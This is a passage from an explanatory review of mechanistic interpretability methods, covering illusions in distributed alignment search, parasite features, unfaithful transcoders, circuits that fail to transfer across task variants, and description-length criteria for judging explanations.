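Several developers of DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider these effects facts about distributed representations. Activations vary in many directions, including some that later parts of the network ignore, and Wu and colleagues see nothing wrong with a useful direction that overlaps with the ignored ones.

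To show this, they apply the main check to neuron 3 in the copying network, which everyone accepts as the real route. Besides neuron 1, that network has a second disconnected direction, because raising neuron 3 by 2 while lowering neuron 2 by 1 also leaves the output unchanged. The direction for neuron 3 is (0, 0, 1), and removing everything disconnected from it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this shorter direction changes the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3, which is only 20% of the original effect, so neuron 3 would also count as an illusion.

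The same calculation leaves the suspicious direction (1, 1, 0) with 40% of its effect, so the wrong direction does better on the check. If we stretch the shortened directions back to a length of 1, both keep their full effect, because the network has only one output and both have become the same direction. Either way, we cannot use the check to tell the real route from the false one in this network. It was more useful in GPT-2, where the two directions gave very different results.

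Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The swap in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4.2% as a null result. They also point out that the log-odds measure can make a trivial change look large. For example, a model whose confidence in the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half of its preference by this measure.

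GPT-2 initially favors the right name by average odds of about 33 to 1. Losing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log odds, lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1. This is a real effect, even though it rarely changes the answer. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share one job, so three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can confirm only the algorithm "give the answer to the other prompt", which is true of any model that gives answers. Wu and colleagues want researchers to learn a direction from many examples and test it on others. The experiment on names did test on new names, objects and sentence templates.

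The two groups agree on most of the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2, they also found the position of the repeated name in the residual stream after layer 8, with about 70% accuracy, and almost nothing in the MLP layer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of coordinates for the copying network would make (1, 1, 0) look like the real route. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on treating attention heads and MLP layers as meaningful units, which they justify on the grounds that the two seem to do different jobs.

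Makelov and colleagues show that a successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses a direction, and Wu and colleagues show that a direction can't be dismissed just because it overlaps with disconnected directions. Someone who only wants to control a network may accept any direction that works, but a researcher who wants to explain how the network normally behaves also needs evidence that the swap used the normal route.

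### Unnatural activations

We can get that evidence by looking at the activations that a swap creates. No input to the copying network produces (2, 1, 1), but none produces (1, 0, 3) either, so the accepted swap also puts the network into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) separates harmless departures from "pernicious" ones. If we treat the three neurons as separate parts, (1, 0, 3) is harmless, because its only oddity is that neuron 1 does not match neuron 3, and neuron 1 has no effect. (2, 1, 1) is pernicious because the output depends on neuron 2, which is normally always 0. The paper calls such a route to the output a hidden pathway.

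Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in language models to test whether DAS would use them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. But when DAS searched for a direction that represents gender, 81–100% of its successful swaps worked mainly through a planted pathway. DAS usually succeeded through these pathways even when Liu prevented it from using the real directions.

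Liu then penalised the search in GPT-2 when it produced unnatural activations in later parts of the network. The share of successes that relied on a planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%. This is encouraging because Liu knew which pathway was real and could check that the penalty helped. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary models contain hidden pathways as easy to exploit as the planted ones.

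### The non-linear representation dilemma

DAS rotates the activations, so it can only find features that lie along straight directions. Some features don't, such as the character count, which Claude 3.5 Haiku stores along a curve. Researchers could replace the rotation with a map that also bends and stretches the activations, but that makes the test much easier to pass.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025) proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task perfectly. Their proof assumes that the network never gives two inputs the same activations, that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can be lined up with the network's layers. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. They consider these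 assumptions reasonable, although some networks break them.

A network that adds three numbers shows why this happens. Suppose someone claims that it adds the first two numbers and then the third. Because every input has its own activations, an unlimited map can work like a dictionary. It matches the activations for 1, 2, 3 with "sum so far 3, third number 3" and those for 4, 5, 6 with "sum so far 9, third number 6". Swapping the second sum into the first entry gives "sum so far 9, third number 3", which the map translates into activations that make the network output 12, as the claim predicts.

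A dictionary for the rival claim that the network adds the last two numbers first would succeed just as well. Each dictionary contains the algorithm it is supposed to test, so its success provides no evidence about how the network adds. Researchers already knew that several algorithms can fit one network, but this method places no limit on which ones fit.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether a computer could find such maps in practice. They repeated the equality experiment using rotations and a reversible neural network as the maps, and scored both on held-out pairs. The score again fell sharply in the third layer with rotations, but it was close to perfect in every layer with the more flexible reversible network, so the scores no longer suggested where the network being studied stores the two comparisons.

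The most flexible map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues had found early signs of this in 2023, when rotations could raise the score in random networks whose hidden layer was far larger than the input, but not in small ones.

The results for language models were more extreme. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on a version of the task with names, such as completing "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm checks which of the two names is repeated and outputs the other. With the flexible map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size almost perfectly. The largest model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but a complex enough map matched the algorithm to that model from the start.

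A random network has no method for choosing the right name, so the map must have supplied one. This is strong evidence that a high score means little when the map is this flexible. Still, not every algorithm is easy to fit in practice, since one algorithm for the equality task stayed at about 50% even with the flexible map. The researchers attribute this to the map being too small.

The maps for the name task also failed on names that had not appeared in training. A dictionary would fail too, because it has no entry for a new name. Testing on new inputs can therefore expose some of these false matches, although the maps in the main experiments worked on new examples made from familiar names.

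Limiting the map to rotations may hide a mechanism that uses curved features, but a flexible map may make it look as if there is a mechanism when none exists. In the Pythia experiments, the scores for rotations followed the model's real performance as it learned much more closely than the scores for flexible maps did. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them inclined to trust straight directions here, but they cannot formally justify it. They advise limiting the map to rotations when there is good reason to expect straight directions, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

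*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) argues that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this does not establish where in the network each of the algorithm's values is. A researcher needs a separate argument that each value has its own part of the network.

### Parasite features

Limiting the map to rotations or other linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers an absurd grammar rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule, so a good test should reject it.

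Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but connects to nothing does not change the model's behavior. In this example, the neuron holds −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", while another direction, which the model uses to choose the verb, holds −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1). As in the copying network, a swap can replace the sum of the two values and keep their difference. Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" changes the sum from −3 to 1 and keeps the difference at −1, which gives (0, 1). The verb becomes plural, as the absurd rule predicts.

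Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant direction in the copying network, the direction that changes the output here is one the model uses all the time to choose verbs, and 1 is an ordinary value for it. Checking whether this direction varies in normal use would therefore not raise suspicion.

Real models often have directions that happen to separate "man" from "woman" without affecting the verb, though they don't contain a spare neuron for gender. Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS. They conclude that a faithful explanation must pass the swap test, but that passing doesn't prove an explanation is faithful.

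Before trusting a high score for an intuitive explanation, a researcher can run the same search for a rule that the model clearly doesn't follow, as a control. If "gender decides the verb" scores almost as well as "number decides the verb", the search is flexible enough to fit either rule, so the high score is not good evidence for the intuitive explanation.

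## Testing an explanation on inputs it was not built from

An explanation can match a network on every input a researcher has checked and still follow a different rule. Someone who had seen only ordinary weeks would think that bins are always collected on Tuesday, and would be wrong in the first week with a Monday holiday. The flexible maps in the Pythia experiments failed similarly on names they had not been trained on.

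Researchers use "in-distribution" for inputs like those used to build an explanation, and "out-of-distribution" for inputs that differ from them systematically. An explanation that someone will rely on in new situations needs testing on both.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

A transcoder is a sparse model that researchers train to predict a layer's output from its input. They can then study the transcoder's features instead of the layer. Lindsey and colleagues used a variant of the transcoder as their readable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

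A sparse autoencoder only describes activations that a layer has already produced, while a transcoder also implies how the layer produced them. That implied method can be wrong even if every feature is easy to label and the predicted outputs are accurate, just as someone could correctly predict a cash register's totals using decimal arithmetic when the register works in binary.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates the problem with a layer that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, so (0.5, −0.3, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.3, 0). Two ReLUs per input are enough:

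|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The layer treats each input separately. In the training data, each input was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and a transcoder trained on this data found almost exactly the features in the formula. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with the first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responded to this one example and produced its whole output, although the layer contains no such feature.

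The transcoder memorised the example because its training penalises active features. A faithful description of the layer needs three active features at (1, 1, 1), one for each input, but a single memorised feature can produce the same output. If the penalty is one point per active feature, memorising lowers it by two points whenever the example appears, or by 0.1 points per training example on average. Doubling either the penalty per feature or the number of repeats would double this reduction. This fits Olah's finding that the product of the penalty and the number of repeats determines whether a memorised feature forms.

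To see how such a feature fails on other inputs, consider a stand-in that has no other features:

output = (1, 1, 1) × ReLU(sum of the three inputs − 2)

| Input | Layer's output | Stand-in's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The stand-in is perfect on the repeated example but outputs nothing when one input changes sign. Olah's transcoder was less extreme because it kept separate features for the three inputs, but it altered them to stay inactive on the repeated example. Someone reading its features would wrongly conclude that the layer treats this combination of inputs as special.

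Olah calls his note very preliminary and compares it to experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Still, it shows that the problem can occur even when a transcoder replaces only one layer and has to predict the real activations that follow.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) supports a more favourable view of transcoders, based on a test network whose true features were known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoder's output directions had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder. The paper attributes the difference to the transcoder having to reproduce what the layer does, and says this constraint rules out the unfaithful solutions available to a sparse autoencoder. The constraint may rule out some of them, but Olah's transcoder had the same constraint and still memorised an example.

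### Jacobian matching

As a remedy, Olah proposes comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their inputs. If the input changes from (1, 1, 1) to (1.1, 1, 1), the layer's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's becomes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1) because it uses only the sum of the inputs.

A layer's Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output. At (1, 1, 1), the layer's table has a 1 where an output meets its own input and 0 everywhere else. The stand-in's table has nine 1s, so six entries differ by 1 and the squared differences add up to 6. Jacobian matching adds this total to the training penalty, which discourages the memorised feature. It can expose the false mechanism using only the repeated example, because the responses show how the outputs would change on slightly different inputs.

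For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the table has a million entries for every example. Olah avoids calculating them all by changing the inputs in a random direction and comparing how the two outputs respond. Averaged over many random directions, this comparison gives the same penalty up to a constant factor. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature but left the features for the three repeated inputs slightly distorted.

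A transcoder can score misleadingly well on this test. For example, the feature ReLU(100x − 99.9) has an activation of only 0.1 when x is 1, but its output changes 100 times as fast as x. A transcoder could use features like this to match the layer's responses while incurring almost no penalty for their activations. Olah reduced the problem with a penalty that depends more on how many features are active than on how large their activations are.

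A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating those neurons makes the output slightly sensitive to the other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for the active feature and nine weak ones that a good explanation should ignore. He therefore recommends a closer but not exact match, which leaves researchers without a clear target. Because the method checks responses only around the training examples, a transcoder could also pass and still be wrong about very different inputs.

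*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how closely the Jacobians of six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models match those of the MLP layers they approximate. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1–0.2 lower than a sparse version of the layer made from its own neurons, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of the match in those layers came from transcoder features that closely resemble single neurons, so by this measure the transcoders' distributed features added very little.

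Olah separates unfaithful explanations from needlessly complicated ones. Describing a character count with separate detectors is needlessly complicated compared with describing it as a curve, but the description can still be accurate. Olah worries more about unfaithful mechanisms, because people can learn true things from a clumsy but faithful transcoder.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

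The same failure occurs when researchers simplify a network directly. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, simplified parts of them, and checked whether the simplified versions still made the same predictions as the originals on new kinds of input.

The main task was matching brackets. After "( [ ] {", the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". The training data had 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The transformer matched brackets perfectly on familiar structures, almost perfectly on new ones, and about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

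Its method resembles one that a person might write. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and an attention head in the second layer uses this depth to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The head computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for every position it can read from, then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

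Friedman and colleagues tried three ways of simplifying this step. The first keeps only the directions along which the keys and queries vary most, much like principal component analysis. The second groups the keys and queries into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. The third makes the head take information only from the best-matching position.

With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures. On new structures, the original still matched brackets almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model by clustering led to the same problem. Anyone who relied on either simplification would have underestimated how well the network handles new inputs.

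Using only the best-matching position, by contrast, made the network look more capable than it was. The simplified version reproduced the original's behaviour on new structures but matched more brackets correctly than the original did at greater depths, so a simplification can pass one test on new inputs and fail another.

The errors suggest that the first two methods failed because they kept coarse information about whether a position is odd or even but lost some of the detail about depth. The simplified models often attended to a bracket that was an even number of positions away from the right one. Whether a position is odd or even is prominent in the keys and queries, and it is useful because there is always an even number of characters between a bracket and its partner.

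A feature can also disappear because it is not needed for the data used in the simplification. For example, one direction might record depths up to 10, and another how far the depth exceeds 10. If depths in the training data never exceed 10, the second direction is always 0 there, so a method that keeps the directions with the most variation would discard it. At a depth of 12 its value would be 2, which the simplified model could not represent. Friedman and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their bracket model.

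They repeated the test with larger transformers that predicted the next character in Java programs. They simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest for precise predictions, such as a closing bracket or a name used earlier. Simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier words left 75% of predictions about repeated words unchanged in Java, and as few as 61% in the other languages.

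Some tests revealed no gap. Deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In a task that turns instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, the simplified models performed as well on new combinations of the verb "jump" as on familiar instructions, but slightly worse on longer sequences. All of these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger errors.

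Refitting a simplification to the new data might reduce some of its errors, but predicting the output better does not guarantee explaining the mechanism better. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this with transcoders for GPT-2 Small. On HaluEval, a dataset of false statements by language models, further training cut the transcoder's effect on GPT-2's prediction error from 0.0473 to 0.0105. But comprehensiveness, which measures how much the result worsens when the supposedly important parts are removed, fell from 0.737 to 0.579. On financial filings, the same training improved both scores.

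### Circuits across variants of one task

Researchers usually look for a circuit using prompts that all have the same form, then describe it as the mechanism for the whole task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits still work when the form of the prompts changes.

Researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks: completing sentences about Mary and John, remembering which object is in which box, adding numbers, and continuing a repeated sequence. One variant replaces the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", and others change which box the question asks about. The researchers found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three language models, and each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections.

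To test a circuit on another variant, they compared its faithfulness score with that of the circuit found on that variant. They counted a failure only if the shortfall was larger than they would expect from the choice of test prompts. In 136 pairs of variants, both circuits worked on the other variant in fewer than a third:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
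|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scored 0.80 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the last box, compared with 0.93 for the last box's own circuit. In all three models, circuits also failed to transfer between names and letters in either direction. In GPT-2 Small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

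The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task, but some of them are weak. In one pair, the circuit for the last box scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, and the third box's own circuit scored 1.08. Rai and colleagues count this as a failure because 0.96 is lower, although it is closer to the perfect score of 1. Under their rule, a circuit can also pass by overshooting 1, as the last box's circuit did when it scored 1.22 on the first box.

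The circuits in these seven pairs also share many connections. The number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either, is 0.30–0.48 for these pairs. This ratio would be about 0.03 for two random sets of connections of the same size, but it is only 0.58 even for circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts. The model may be using partly shared mechanisms, so "a different mechanism for each variant" could oversimplify as much as "one mechanism for the task".

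A circuit can have a high faithfulness score even if it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found on each task separately. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. Describing the mixed circuit as a single method would therefore be a mistake, because it contains two. With a cruder search method, however, the mixed circuit scored only 0.08 on boxes, so mixing tasks does not always produce a circuit that scores well on both.

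Rai and colleagues suggest sorting prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. The sorting largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, although the researchers set the number of groups. The groups' circuits showed a clear division between the variants in only four of those pairs, compared with two when the groups were random. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than chance.

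### Predicting when a model will be right

A known mechanism can still be useful on new inputs if researchers can check whether the model is using it. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this idea to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on altered prompts.

Huang and colleagues use a method they call counterfactual simulation to predict whether a model's answer to a new kind of prompt is right. Suppose the task is to name the country a city is in. The researchers first use distributed alignment search (DAS) on familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to find the pattern of activation that carries the country. They then give the model a new kind of prompt about Lima, and it answers "Peru". They copy the country pattern from this run into runs on familiar prompts,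 such as one about Paris. If the model now answers "Peru" on the familiar prompts, the pattern works as it normally does, and the researchers predict that the answer to the new prompt is right. If it doesn't, the model probably reached that answer in some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

They compared it with two simpler predictors. One is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the end of the prompt. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1:

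| Change to the prompts | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in a different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Misleading extra option in a quiz | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor in eight of ten tests on unfamiliar prompts. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar prompts, where a simpler predictor sometimes did better. On the original price questions, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. Changing the currency symbol reduced the probe's score to 0.627, so the probe had relied largely on a cue that worked only on familiar prompts.

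In another experiment, each prompt gave two example cities from one country and then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and the best confidence score (0.933) did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.932). With examples from Suriname, the model was right only 72% of the time, so a warning of likely errors would be more useful. The best confidence score fell to 0.739 on these prompts, but counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931.

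Even a partial explanation can help. For the quiz, which covers subjects from algebra to law, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model keeps track of the option it has chosen, not how it works out the answer. Counterfactual simulation based on this partial explanation scored higher than confidence when the quiz had a misleading option, but lower on the original questions (0.785 versus 0.810).

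The method takes more computation than the alternatives because it runs the model many extra times for every prediction. It also needs a researcher to propose the mechanism in advance and, like DAS, is limited to straight directions. Patterns that scored higher on swap tests generally predicted correctness better, except near a perfect score. Some patterns in early layers had strong effects when swapped but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model computes those patterns easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

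Counterfactual simulation would also miss errors where the model retrieves the wrong country and then uses it in the normal way. When it does detect that the familiar mechanism has failed, it doesn't show what the model is doing instead, so a researcher would know to distrust the explanation on that input but would still need a new one.

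## Weighing accuracy against simplicity

When an explanation fails on some inputs, researchers can often repair it by adding an exception. Each exception makes the explanation longer and harder to use, so researchers need a way to judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra length.

The minimum description length rule measures both in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Imagine telling a friend exactly what a network outputs on a list of inputs that she already has. The message could consist of an explanation followed by corrections for the cases it gets wrong:

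total length = bits for the explanation + bits for its errors

According to the rule, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total.

### A short explanation and an accurate one

Suppose a network answers every question with yes or no. One explanation of it takes 20 bits to state and is wrong in 10% of cases. Another takes 200 bits and is wrong in 1%. Because there are only two possible answers, knowing that an explanation is wrong about a case is enough to correct it, so the corrections only have to mark the wrong cases.

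An efficient code uses few bits for common events and many for rare ones. An event with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which can be a fraction of a bit because the code covers many cases together. For the short explanation, marking a case as correct takes −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, and marking it as an error takes −log₂ 0.1, or 3.322 bits. The average is:

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per case

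The same calculation gives 0.081 bits per case for the long explanation. It saves 0.388 bits per case, so it needs 180 ÷ 0.388, or about 464, cases to make up for its extra 180 bits:

| Cases | Total for the 20-bit explanation | Total for the 200-bit explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 208 |
| 464 | 238 | 237 |
| 1,000 | 489 | 281 |
| 10,000 | 4,710 | 1,008 |

With fewer than 38 cases, neither explanation is worth sending, because listing the network's answers takes only one bit each.

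The calculation assumes that errors fall at random. If they follow a pattern, as when bin collection moves only in holiday weeks, a short description of the pattern takes fewer bits than marking each error. The calculation also assumes only two possible answers. With ten possible answers, the friend needs another 3.17 bits per error to learn which of the other nine is right, and the long explanation becomes the better choice after about 267 cases.

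Every error counts the same, so a mistake about a harmless question has the same weight as one about a dangerous question. The error rates also have to stay the same on new cases, but they often don't when the inputs change. The person receiving the explanation must already know the language it uses. "The verb agrees with the subject" is a short explanation for someone who knows grammar, but anyone else would first need a definition of a subject.

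The number of cases is the hardest part to settle for a neural network, because researchers can run the network on as many inputs as they like. With enough inputs, the more accurate explanation always has the smaller total, however long it is. One solution is to count only the cases in which someone will use the explanation.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) recommends setting a limit on the error and choosing the simplest explanation within it, rather than adding the two lengths. Statisticians usually apply that rule to noisy data, where a complicated model may be fitting the noise, but researchers have a trained network's complete formula. With a 5% limit, only the 200-bit explanation qualifies. With a 15% limit, both qualify and the 20-bit one is better, regardless of the number of cases.

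The limit can depend on how someone will use the explanation, but the rule doesn't determine what the limit should be. Because a low average error can hide dangerous errors, Gauderis and colleagues also let the user choose the inputs on which to measure the error.

### Description length for sparse autoencoders

Judging sparse autoencoders by how few features they use at once favours ever longer lists of increasingly specialised features. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed measuring description length instead.

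To send the activations for one token, someone has to say which features are active and how strongly. If the list contains D features, picking one of them takes log₂ D bits. This gives an upper limit:

bits per token = active features × (bits per activation + log₂ D)

One sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features and uses about 65 of them per token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its activation and 14.6 bits to identify which feature it is, so a token takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits.

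At the other extreme, the list could contain one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, but specifying which one would take 1,999 bits. The paper gives a total of 13,993 bits, which is 7 times 1,999, but its formula adds 7 and 1,999, which gives 2,006. The ordinary sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin than the paper reports.

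These totals leave out the list, which the friend needs to turn features back into activations. If each of its numbers also takes 7 bits, the list for GPT-2 takes 25,000 × 768 × 7, or about 134 million bits. Using the list saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending the activations directly, so the total savings exceed the size of the list after about 34,000 tokens. A list with an entry for every possible text would be far too long to write down. The comparison still somewhat favours the sparse autoencoder, because it reproduces only 93% of the variance and the other two methods reproduce all of it. A complete total would include the bits needed to correct the remaining 7%.

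Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. They trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes and compared those that had the same reconstruction error. Short lists produced features for small fragments of digits, and very long lists produced features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. A list of intermediate length gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging because a person would probably also choose strokes, but handwritten digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

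Description length can also show when a sparse autoencoder should keep two concepts separate. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something red, 10% contain a square, and the two are independent, so 1% contain both. A list could have one feature for red and one for square, or it could have three features, for red alone, square alone and both together. The list of three uses fewer features on average, but stating which ones are active takes more bits:

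| | Average active features | Bits per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Red, square | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| Red alone, square alone, both | 0.19 | 0.954 |

A separate feature for red squares becomes worth having when red and square nearly always appear together. If 8% of pictures contain both, for example, the list of three takes only 0.685 bits per picture.

A short description can still be impossible to understand if the meaning of each feature depends on the others. A list of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs, far too many for anyone to study. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require that people can understand each feature separately and then add up the results. Description length helps to choose only among explanations that meet this requirement.

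### Activations, weights or computation

A short description of a network's activations may leave out how the network computes them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe the weights instead. They split each weight matrix in a small language model, with 67 million weights, into a sum of simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that the model would need only a few of them on any input, and so that removing the others in any combination would barely change the output.

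The requirement about removing pieces in any combination guards against the kind of memorising that Olah saw in his transcoder. Without it, someone could design a separate piece for every training example to produce the right output for that example alone. Such a lookup table fails the requirement because adding pieces made for other examples would change the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues also want a short description of the computation, including the nonlinear steps, rather than just a short list of weights. They regard the length of the list as a substitute for the length of that description. For example, the neuron that outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1 has a weight of 0.8 for each of two concepts. A reader given only this short list of weights would not know that neither concept has any effect on its own. Bushnaq and colleagues say that nobody yet has a general measure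 of how simple a computation is.

In a theoretical example from Bushnaq and colleagues, supposedly inactive parts of a network can change the output, but only if someone removes a very specific set of pieces on a very specific input. They think leaving these parts out of the description is usually worth the small loss of faithfulness, because the description becomes much shorter and keeps nearly all its predictions. That is reasonable when the exceptions involve only interventions that nobody would perform, but less so if they involve unusual prompts that a user might type.

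Their own decomposition has larger gaps. They had a computer search for harmful combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces and measured how far the model's predictions moved, where 0 means no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. The few pieces that seem to explain an output can be a good summary of what the model normally does, but researchers can't yet assume that everything else is irrelevant.

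### The explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply their answers to neural networks. They define a set of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, and give formulas for most of them. Accuracy and fruitfulness are both probabilities:

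accuracy = probability of the data used to build the explanation, if the explanation is true

fruitfulness = probability of later data, if the explanation is true

On 100 cases with ten errors, for example, the 20-bit explanation has an accuracy of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰. This number is tiny, so its base-2 logarithm, −46.9, is easier to work with. Fruitfulness is the same calculation on new inputs that were not used to build the explanation.

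Simplicity can mean three things:

- Parsimony is the number of things that the explanation refers to.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits, given what the reader already knows.
- Complexity is usually the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it.

Measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. An explanation that refers to one neuron with a table of a thousand special cases is more parsimonious than one that refers to three simple neurons, but it is less concise because it takes far more bits to state. Writing out the first million digits of π takes over three million bits, at about 3.3 bits per digit, but a very short program can produce them. Sparse autoencoders are usually measured by the number of active features, which is a form of parsimony. In the example of red squares, the most parsimonious list was not the most concise.

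None of the three reflects how hard an explanation is for a person to understand, as the zip file example showed. Gauderis and colleagues distinguish the bits needed to describe a network's parts from the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. On their account, a change that saves 100 bits of the first kind but adds 150 of the second makes the explanation worse. Researchers have made more progress in reducing the first number than the second, which varies from person to person.

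The virtue closest to a rule for choosing is hard-to-varyness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is easy to vary if people can keep adjusting it to fit awkward data, as astronomers could by adding another epicycle. The formula is:

hard-to-varyness = log accuracy − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it gives a higher value. With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, the value is the negative of the total description length. On 100 cases, the short explanation scores −67 and the long one −208. On 1,000 cases, they score −489 and −281.

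Whether an exception is worth adding to a rule depends on the amount of data. The rule "Bins go on Tuesday" is wrong in five weeks a year, and marking those weeks takes about 24 bits a year. If the exception for Monday holidays takes 60 bits to state, adding it makes the total description longer for someone with one year of records. It makes the total shorter for someone with three years, who would otherwise need about 72 bits to mark the wrong weeks.

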